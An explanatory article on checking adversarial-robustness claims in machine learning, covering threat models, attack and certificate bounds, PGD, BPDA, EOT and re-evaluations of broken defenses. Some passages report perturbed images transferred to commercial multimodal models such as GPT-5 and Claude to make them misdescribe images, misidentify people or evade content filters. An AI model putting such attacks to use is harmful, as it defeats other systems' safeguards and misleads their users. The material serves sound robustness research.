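# Checking claims of adversarial robustness in machine learning research

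## What does a claim of adversarial robustness say, and what would verify it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Researchers know the problem best from image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Over the past decade or so, they have proposed many defenses, meaning training methods, filters or added components that should keep a model correct under such changes. The paper behind each defense usually reports how accurate the model stayed when its developers attacked it. Many of those figures fell sharply once other people attacked the same model. A figure such as "60% robust accuracy" means little unless the reader knows which changes the attacker could make and how hard anyone tried to break the model.

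In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

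The shifts caused the misclassification because of their direction. Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss, a one-step attack they named the fast gradient sign method. They explained that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. If part of a network sums n inputs with weights of average size m, then n changes of size ε that all push the sum in the same direction move it by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum moves by 10.5. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.03, because they mostly cancel.

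Random testing is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. Large commercial models are vulnerable too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered images within a fixed per-pixel limit and got GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe something other than what the images showed.

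### The parts of a claim

A full claim of adversarial robustness names the model, the data, the threat model, the distance, the budget and the resulting number. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives a typical strong claim: 95% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, under a max-norm attack of size 0.3. This is nearly complete, but a tester would still need the trained model (with any filter in front of it), the list of test images, and a statement of what the attacker knows.

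The threat model specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and its defense. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps with some knowledge of the training data. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything except small secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers generated separately for each input. Cryptographers have followed the same rule since the nineteenth century.

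The distance and the budget define what the attacker may change. If δ is the list of changes to all pixel values, the max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a max-norm budget of 0.3, a black pixel may brighten to 0.3 and a white one may darken to 0.7. Carlini shows a handwritten 7 that a simple classifier classifies as a 0 after changes within that budget.

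*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defenses, set the budgets that much of the field uses. It allows changes of up to 8/255 in the max norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and up to 4/255 in the max norm on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Results under one norm do not convert into results under the other. An attacker who changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a Euclidean change of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. An attacker who uses the whole Euclidean budget on one value changes it by 0.5, about sixteen times the max-norm budget.

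Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense needs a stated threat model so that its robustness claim can be falsified. Without one, either no experiment can contradict the claim or a trivial one can, since an attacker without limits could replace the picture with another. Critics must also keep to the threat model. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a Euclidean norm of 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change may be useful research, but it does not break the defense.

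Norm limits only crudely represent what a real attacker can do, such as rotating the image or sticking something on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the convention, arguing that a model which fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. A model that withstands those small changes may still fail under realistic ones, so even a perfectly verified robustness figure covers only the changes in its own threat model.

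### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which every permitted change leaves the label correct. For n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier f:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × number of images i such that f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker may also leave an image unchanged (δ = 0), so any image the model already misclassifies counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

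The claim is hard to verify because it covers every allowed change to the image. Even counting only the whole steps of an 8-bit image, a max-norm budget of 8/255 gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture up to 17 settings, which makes up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures to check. There are cleverer methods than listing them all, but Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

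Testers therefore use attacks and certificates to bound a model's true robust accuracy. An attack tries some of the permitted changes to an image. If one of them produces a wrong label, the image is not robust, and anybody can check this by running the model on the altered image. If none does, a harmful change may still exist among those the attack never tried, so the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack is an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction on a given image. Proof methods fail on many images that are robust, so the share of images that are both correctly labeled and certified is a lower bound.

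Suppose a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images when there is no attack. Attack A breaks 400 of the 900, which leaves accuracy at 50%, and attack B breaks 420, which leaves it at 48%. The attacks overlap on 320 images, so together they break 400 + 420 − 320 = 500 and leave 400 correct. The upper bound on robust accuracy is therefore 40%, not the 48% left by attack B alone. A certification method then proves that no allowed change can break 300 of the remaining 400 images. True robust accuracy on this sample lies between 30% and 40%, because nobody has found a change that breaks the other 100 images or proved that none exists.

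Real evaluations show the same effect. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and counted a model as robust on an image only if all four failed. On one CIFAR-10 model, the attacks gave robust accuracies of 56.64%, 35.93%, 35.41% and 61.30% separately, and 34.22% together. The robust accuracy originally reported for the model was 57.23%, close to what a tester would have found by running only the weaker attacks.

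The results also carry sampling error, because the 1,000 images are only a sample of those the model might be given. If they are a random draw, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1−p)/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points at both 30% and 40%. Allowing two standard errors on each side widens the range for the whole population to roughly 27% to 43%. This calculation also assumes that nobody tuned the defense on the test images. Testing ten times as many images would cut the sampling error to about a third, but the ten-point gap between the bounds shrinks only when somebody finds a stronger attack or a tighter proof. Certificates need the same allowance for sampling error because, as Carlini and colleagues stress, such proofs hold for specific inputs and guarantee nothing about the next one.

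### Projected gradient descent

Most of the upper bounds in this field come from one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard. PGD repeats the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, with smaller steps and a correction after each. For a max-norm budget, it works as follows.

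1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the range from x − ε to x + ε back to the edge of that range, and keep it a legal pixel value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then look at the model's label. If it is wrong, the attack has succeeded.

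In symbols, with Π for the projection and θ for the model's weights:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. With these settings, a pixel value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, it moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The attack updates all 3,072 values in the image this way at the same time. For a Euclidean budget, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shortens δ whenever it grows longer than ε.

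The same procedure also serves as a defense. Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For the inner maximum, PGD searches for the change to each training image that raises the loss most. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This method, called adversarial training, is one of the few early defenses that kept much of their reported accuracy under later attacks.

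The upper bound depends on how much effort goes into the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single CIFAR-10 model and measured 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also attacked a single MNIST model, whose accuracy fell from 95.6% under a one-step attack to 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

Mądry and colleagues had some grounds for thinking that PGD finds most of the adversarial examples that exist. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked PGD against exact results in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For some small MNIST networks, their solver either found an adversarial example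 or proved that none exists for every test image. The table gives robust accuracy, converted from their error rates, for four networks of the same design, each at a different max-norm budget.

| Budget ε | PGD (upper bound) | Exact value | Earlier certificate (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

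At the smallest budget, PGD was off by about a quarter of a point. At the largest, it overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points, and the older certificates understated it by more than thirteen. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. Even a well-behaved PGD run can therefore overstate a model's robustness, though this does not refute the conjecture, which concerned other gradient attacks and not exact solvers. Gradient masking, in which a property of a model or its code makes the gradients useless to PGD, causes worse errors.

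Exact answers are rare because they take a lot of computation. The networks in the table have fewer than 5,000 internal units, and a full run over the test set took about ten hours on eight processors. For some larger models, the two bounds are still close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model with a proven lower bound of 93.32% and reduced the upper bound from the originally reported 96.38% to 93.96%.

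### What a single counterexample can refute

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, separate certified claims from empirical ones by the evidence it takes to overturn them. A certified claim concerns a particular image: no change within ε alters the prediction. One change that does so, within the budget, refutes it. The damage also spreads, because the same method and the same code produced all the other certificates, and a mistake in either puts every one of them in doubt. (Some certificates are probabilistic and come with a small stated chance of error, so a lone failure there has to be weighed against that chance.)

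An empirical claim of robustness is an average over many images, so it allows for some failures. If 400 of 1,000 images survive testing, the tester has already counted the other 600 as broken. A critic who breaks one more lowers the figure from 40.0% to 39.9%, which is too small a change to refute the claim.

"40% robust accuracy" can be read in two ways. It can be the result of an experiment in which the model classified 400 of 1,000 images correctly under particular attacks, and no later attack can make that false. It can also be an estimate of how the model would fare against any attacker within the threat model, in which case a stronger attack can lower it, and what matters is by how much. Authors usually run the experiment and want readers to draw the broader conclusion. More failed attacks cannot prove that conclusion, because robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a negative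 goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works.

### Four kinds of check

Reproduction means independently obtaining the reported results with the authors' code or data. In the example, a second team runs the code and again finds 400 survivors. This rules out a typing error, a lucky run or a missing file. It doesn't show whether the attacks in the code were any good. Carlini found a bug in the evaluation code for a defense that a leading security conference had accepted in 2024. Rerunning the original code would have repeated the error, but when he changed one line, the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

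Replication means obtaining the results with an implementation written without the authors' code. It can expose a bug that reproduction would repeat, and it shows whether the paper describes everything the defense needs. But it takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues mention an analysis of defenses from a 2018 conference in which rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. If the results don't match, it is hard to tell whether the mistake is in the original work or the replication. And if the paper prescribes a weak attack, a careful replication will produce the same inflated result.

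Re-evaluation means testing a published defense with new or stronger attacks, and it most directly tests the broader reading of the claim. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one; for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues built adaptive attacks, each designed for the specific defense being tested, against thirteen published defenses and substantially reduced the claimed robustness of every one. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

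A re-evaluation can only lower the upper bound, though. If a new attack fails to lower it, the defense may be sound or the attack may be weak, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. Re-evaluations are also scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed defenses. RobustBench fills some of the gap, because its organisers run the standard attacks on submitted models themselves rather than relying on reported figures.

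In peer review, referees judge before publication whether a paper's argument and evidence are sound. They can notice a missing threat model, a budget that makes no sense or a list of attacks too weak for the claim. But they cannot find a faulty line of code from the manuscript alone, or learn what an untried attack would do. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed review at one of the three main machine learning conferences, and almost all of those papers already included adaptive attacks by their own authors.

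## Why do robustness evaluations go wrong?

Many overturned robustness claims relied on attacks that searched badly. One common cause is gradient masking, which leaves PGD without a useful direction even though the model is as easy to fool as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by the design of the defense itself. Some defenses contain a component with no usable gradient, some add randomness that changes the gradient from run to run, and some involve computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Even with usable gradients, evaluations fail when testers stop the attack too soon, aim it at the wrong target or compare the result with a weak baseline.

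### A rounding step, worked by hand

In a toy example, a picture has two pixels, with a left value of 0.62 and a right value of 0.42. A defense rounds each value to the nearest tenth before classification to try to remove small changes. The classifier's score is the rounded left value minus the rounded right value minus 0.05. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here the score is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the classifier correctly outputs "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.08, in steps of 0.02.

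PGD moves each pixel according to how the loss responds to a slight change in that pixel. By the chain rule, this is the loss's response to the rounded value multiplied by the rounded value's response to the pixel. After a tiny change, 0.62 still rounds to 0.6, so the second factor is zero, and so is the product. PGD therefore moves each pixel by 0.02 × 0 = 0. After a thousand steps the picture is still (0.62, 0.42), and the tester counts it as robust. A random start would land on an adversarial example only about 2% of the time here, and far less often in a real image, where many pixels have to move the right way together.

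Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this situation. The attacker runs the real rounding step to get the model's answer (the forward pass), but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient (the backward pass). Rounding hardly changes its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. PGD can now find a usable direction, darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one.

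| Step | Pixels (left, right) | After rounding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62, 0.42 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.15 | cat |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.44 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.15 | cat |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.46 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.05 | cat |
| 3 | 0.56, 0.48 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.05 | cat |
| 4 | 0.54, 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.05 | dog |

Both pixels have moved by exactly 0.08, which is within the attack's budget, so the model was never robust on this picture. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each direction is only approximately right. Keeping the real component in the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both passes, the attack became much weaker against one defense and useless against another.

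Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense, failed in much the same way as the toy example. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers designed an attack for this format. The attack left a CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced that to 0%. When the developers added adversarial training, they measured 80%, but BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The developers had trained the model against their own weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

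### When BPDA makes the attack weaker

The opposite error, common in tests of diffusion purifiers, is to use BPDA on a component that already has a good gradient. These defenses add random noise to an incoming picture and then use an image-generating network to remove the noise in many small steps, which should remove the attacker's changes too. Every step is differentiable, so the exact gradient exists, but computing it takes a lot of memory and time. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most papers on purification treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still use BPDA, citing the computation that exact gradients require.

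The identity function is a good replacement only for components that leave their input nearly unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared purifiers on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression largely meet this condition, whereas diffusion purifiers alter the image's structure. In an extreme case, a component that turned every picture into its negative would have a slope of −1, and an attacker who assumed +1 would push every pixel the wrong way.

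In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured the difference on two diffusion purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, using 256 CIFAR-10 images and a max-norm budget of 8/255. Since purification is random, they purified each attacked image ten times and scored the results in two ways. The strict score counts an image as robust only if the classifier gets all ten copies right, and the majority score uses the most common of the ten labels.

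| Purifier and score | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, strict | 32.81% | 17.19% |
| DiffPure, majority | 72.27% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, strict | 27.73% | 7.03% |
| GDMP, majority | 53.52% | 16.80% |

A tester who relied on BPDA would have overstated DiffPure's majority score by 33 points. More elaborate replacements can also fail. In a limited test, *Keep It Real* (2025) used a neural network in place of a diffusion purifier, but the network's gradients were no more useful than random noise, and the attack left accuracy at 69%. Another attack on a diffusion purifier, using 100 steps of PGD, left worst-case accuracy at 14.1%.

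Using BPDA on a differentiable component can be justified, since the exact gradient may be useless. PixelDefend's developers ruled out attacks on their whole system, an earlier purifier, because its gradients vanished and took too much computation. They reported 46% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% using BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues recommend BPDA only after simpler ways of getting a gradient have failed.

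### Randomness that hides the gradient

Some defenses resize the picture by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network each time they run. An attacker who computes the gradient once learns how to fool that particular run, which will not happen again. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

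∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ], where t is the random transformation

Suppose the true slope at some pixel is +1 and the defense adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the right sign only 63% of the time. Averaging ten runs raises this to 85%, and averaging 128 runs gives the right sign almost always. PGD under the max norm uses only the sign of the slope, so these percentages are the share of pixels it moves in the right direction.

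The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops parts of a network's internal signals, used an attack with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of a longer attack and reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10. Another defense, which randomly resizes and pads the image, kept 32.8% accuracy in its original evaluation, where the attack covered a small fixed set of random patterns. The paper described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random samples of the patterns, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

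Randomness also affects how testers count successes. If a defended model misclassifies an altered image on 20% of runs, a tester who submits it once will probably record a failed attack. An attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Whether an attacker gets ten attempts depends on the threat model. A login system may block the attacker after a few tries, but a spam filter usually won't.

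### Numbers too small to store

Defensive distillation, an early defense, masks gradients through numerical rounding. A classifier turns its class scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each class's probability proportional to e^(z/T). Developers train a distilled network at a high "temperature" T, such as 30, then set T back to 1 to use it. Training at T = 30 tends to make the scores about 30 times larger. If the correct class would normally lead the runner-up by 7 points, it now leads by 210. The runner-up's probability drops from about 0.001 to about 10⁻⁹¹, which is too small for the usual 32-bit format, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores zero for every wrong class and exactly 1 for the correct one, so the loss and its gradient are both zero.

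The attacker can undo this by dividing the scores by a constant before computing the gradient. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the scores and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. Their attack made the network give 96.4% of MNIST images a wrong label chosen in advance, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

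Later defenses had similar numerical faults. One used many small models whose combined outputs act as an error-correcting code, and a chain of mathematical functions at the defense's output made the gradients fragile. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 57% to 5% by removing part of the chain and trying several target labels for each image. A programming error can also mask gradients. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the one-line bug mentioned earlier did this in the defense Sabre.

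### Attacks stopped too early

One defense in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues trained several models to differ in their predictions, and it did not appear to mask gradients. Its developers had run PGD and similar attacks for ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. At that step size, a pixel that starts at its original value can change by the full budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. One step in the wrong direction leaves it at 80% of the budget.

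Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time, which shows how much each shortcut had inflated the defense's measured accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. They then ran a newer attack on the remaining images and reached 0%. The defense's developers could not have used that last attack, which appeared after their defense, but they could have made all the earlier changes.

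Researchers who test whether outsiders can reconstruct a model's training images have run into the same problem. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the loss function of a standard reconstruction attack and raised its learning rate tenfold. Against one privacy defense, the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

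### Attacks not adapted to the defense

An attack may run to completion with correct gradients and still optimize the wrong objective. This can happen when developers train a model with a new loss function and the attack uses the old one. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in the evaluation of a defense that trains the network to place each class near its own fixed target point. When their attack optimized the distance to those points directly, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

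An evaluation can also fail because its attack is too complicated. Another defense had a detector for each class but used only the one for the label the model predicted. Its developers wrote an adaptive attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once, which was much harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time, fooled only that label's detector, and kept the best result, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. They found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

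Sometimes the attacker can ignore the defense. AmI, a detector for face recognition, compares a network with a modified copy of itself and rejects any image on which the two disagree. NeurIPS selected the AmI paper for a spotlight presentation in 2018, which put it in the top 3% of submissions. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019), Carlini attacked only the unmodified network, aiming for a random wrong label with high confidence, and tried again whenever the detector rejected the image. Every image eventually got through, after a median of 25 attempts. The AmI paper had stated no threat model, so Carlini had to ask its developers what attack budget they intended.

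### Weak baselines

A defense can look good because its developers compared it with a weaker model than those already available. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a defense that reduces each handwritten digit to the 25 directions in which the training images vary most. A small network with this defense was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network using the full image. But the network was of an old type, and an undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool than the defended one. Adding the reduction to a convolutional network did not make it more robust.

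Comparisons between attacks can also go wrong when one attack is poorly implemented. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random runs can mislead an attack on a diffusion purifier, and proposed an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable runs. Against DiffPure it left a strict score of 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for PGD with supposedly exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues found faults in the gradient code behind these figures, and much of the new attack's apparent advantage had come from the poor implementation of its competitor. When they reran the comparison with their own code and with AutoAttack as the standard attack, the strict score was 10.16% under the new attack and 17.19% under AutoAttack. On the majority score the two attacks differed by only three images out of 256, and against GDMP the standard attack was clearly better.

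### The re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020

Most of what the field knows about these errors comes from three studies, each of which tested a group of defenses.

In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers on the subject. They tried each detector against an attacker who doesn't know it exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained parameters. Six of the ten performed much worse than believed even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. One detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks but only 81% from the stronger one, and it also rejected 28% of normal images. Against attacks tailored to them, five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets.

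Tailoring the attacks took some effort. One detector looks for images whose label varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They could have reported this as partial robustness, but they looked for the reason, found that their loss function was unsuitable for gradient descent, and replaced it.

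Athalye and colleagues (2018) examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each defense under its own paper's threat model and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They count six of these as completely broken and one, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. "Completely" slightly overstates the result, since the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the figures leave out any adversarial training that the developers had added. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. In their conclusion, they include it among the seven defenses they circumvented.

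Tramèr and colleagues estimate that nearly all defenses were being tested with adaptive attacks by 2020, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Even so, they broke all thirteen defenses they examined without needing new techniques. They concluded that the tools for a proper test already existed but that developers were using them badly, often by copying an attack that had broken some earlier defense. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

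### Defenses that have held up

Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for two of the nine defenses they examined, because the developers of both had already run strong attacks. The more important of the two was adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks, close to what Mądry and colleagues had measured themselves. The other, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% when the attacks could change the images by about half as much, and its developers had claimed only 16%.

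Adding components to adversarial training has often made it worse. Tramèr and colleagues were able to break one adversarially trained model almost completely because its developers had added a component that deliberately masks gradients. Another defense averages the model's answers over random blends of the input with other images. Its reported accuracy was 57%, but its real accuracy was 43.9%, hardly better than the 42.5% of the same model without blending.

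Adversarial training under the max norm also gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. Kassis and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, and accuracy fell to 0.78%. They limited these changes by a measure of visual similarity, so the result does not contradict a claim about the max norm. Adversarial training has not made deployed systems safe either. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and used the altered pictures against commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they tried to make systems misidentify people or to evade content filters, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

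### Recent cases: diffusion purifiers and spiking networks

The same errors recur in evaluations of newer kinds of defense. DiffPure's developers computed its gradients with an approximation called the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found this attack flawed and proposed two replacements, which it also considers insufficient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations that put DiffPure's robust accuracy at 46.84% and 45.83%, well below the original claims. Kassis and colleagues got a similar 48.05% when they scored a single purification per image. Their strict score was much lower, at 17.19%, mainly because it counted ten purifications per image. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many attempts an attacker should get.

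MimicDiffusion is a purifier that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The developers' attack therefore received no meaningful signal, and they reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the missing derivatives restored, Kassis and colleagues measured a strict score of 2.73% and a majority score of 25.78%. *TARO* (2026), a later paper that proposes a purifier containing an optimization loop, states that a correct attack must carry these second-order derivatives through the whole loop.

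Each neuron in a spiking neural network outputs either 0 or 1, depending on whether a running total has passed a threshold. As with rounding, the true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Developers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the slope of the jump with a smooth bump. A narrow bump is more accurate but vanishes for most neurons, and widening it to reach more of them makes it less accurate. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testers commonly reuse the training surrogate in their attacks, which can give a false sense of security.

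Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjusted the width of the surrogate's bump for each neuron and each input during the attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate rose from 75% with the usual surrogate to 88% with the new method and an improved version of PGD. For one type of spiking neuron, an earlier specialised attack succeeded 43% of the time and the new one 98.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that, after 100 steps, two published attacks did worse than the basic method they were supposed to improve on. The papers that introduced those attacks had compared them after only ten steps. Even after 1,000 steps, success rates were still rising slowly. The problem also affects adversarial training, because developers of spiking networks usually train against five to ten steps of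 the weak attack.

### What the failure counts can and cannot estimate

Re-evaluations have broken ten out of ten, seven out of nine and thirteen out of thirteen defenses, but these rates may overstate how many published defenses are broken. Researchers have good reason to choose defenses that look breakable, since a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Suppose that 80 of 200 published defenses are badly flawed. If researchers test a quarter of the flawed defenses and one in sixty of the sound ones, they will test 20 flawed defenses and 2 sound ones. They will report a failure rate of 91% when the true rate is 40%.

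The three studies differ in their exposure to this bias. Carlini's papers on AmI and Sabre each concern a single chosen target and provide no rate. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that clearly illustrated some idea, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They published every evaluation they started, so they did not hide failed attacks, but their sample was still not random. Carlini and Wagner selected detectors by publication date, which is harder to bias, though their sample covers only the earliest ones.

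The ICLR study is the best basis for estimating a failure rate, because Athalye and colleagues included every defense that met their criteria. But it covers only nine papers from one conference in one year. If they were a random sample of a larger group, seven failures out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. Developers have also changed their methods since then.

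Croce and Hein tested a broader sample of 49 models with AutoAttack, and only 27% lost more than ten points of robust accuracy. That figure probably understates the problem, because standard attack suites are not adapted to individual defenses. Tramèr and colleagues compared results on four defenses that both studies covered, and found that AutoAttack only partly broke two that their tailored attacks had broken completely.

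## Which tests expose a weak evaluation?

Tailored attacks take time and skill, so it helps to know which published evaluations are worth checking with one. Some tests need only the results reported in the paper. Others need the trained model and the attack code, and one recent audit requires retraining the model. All of these tests are more reliable for showing that an evaluation is weak than for confirming that it is strong.

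### Checks that need only the paper

Some robust accuracy figures are impossible for any model. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by up to 0.5. Every pixel is then close enough to 0.5 for the attacker to turn every test image into the same solid gray picture. A model that gives this picture a single label is correct only for the images of one class, so its robust accuracy against this attack cannot exceed the share of the most common class. A model that answers at random does no better on average. In the MNIST test set, the most common digit is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so the limit is 11.35%. Carlini rounds it to 10%, which is the exact limit for CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally large.

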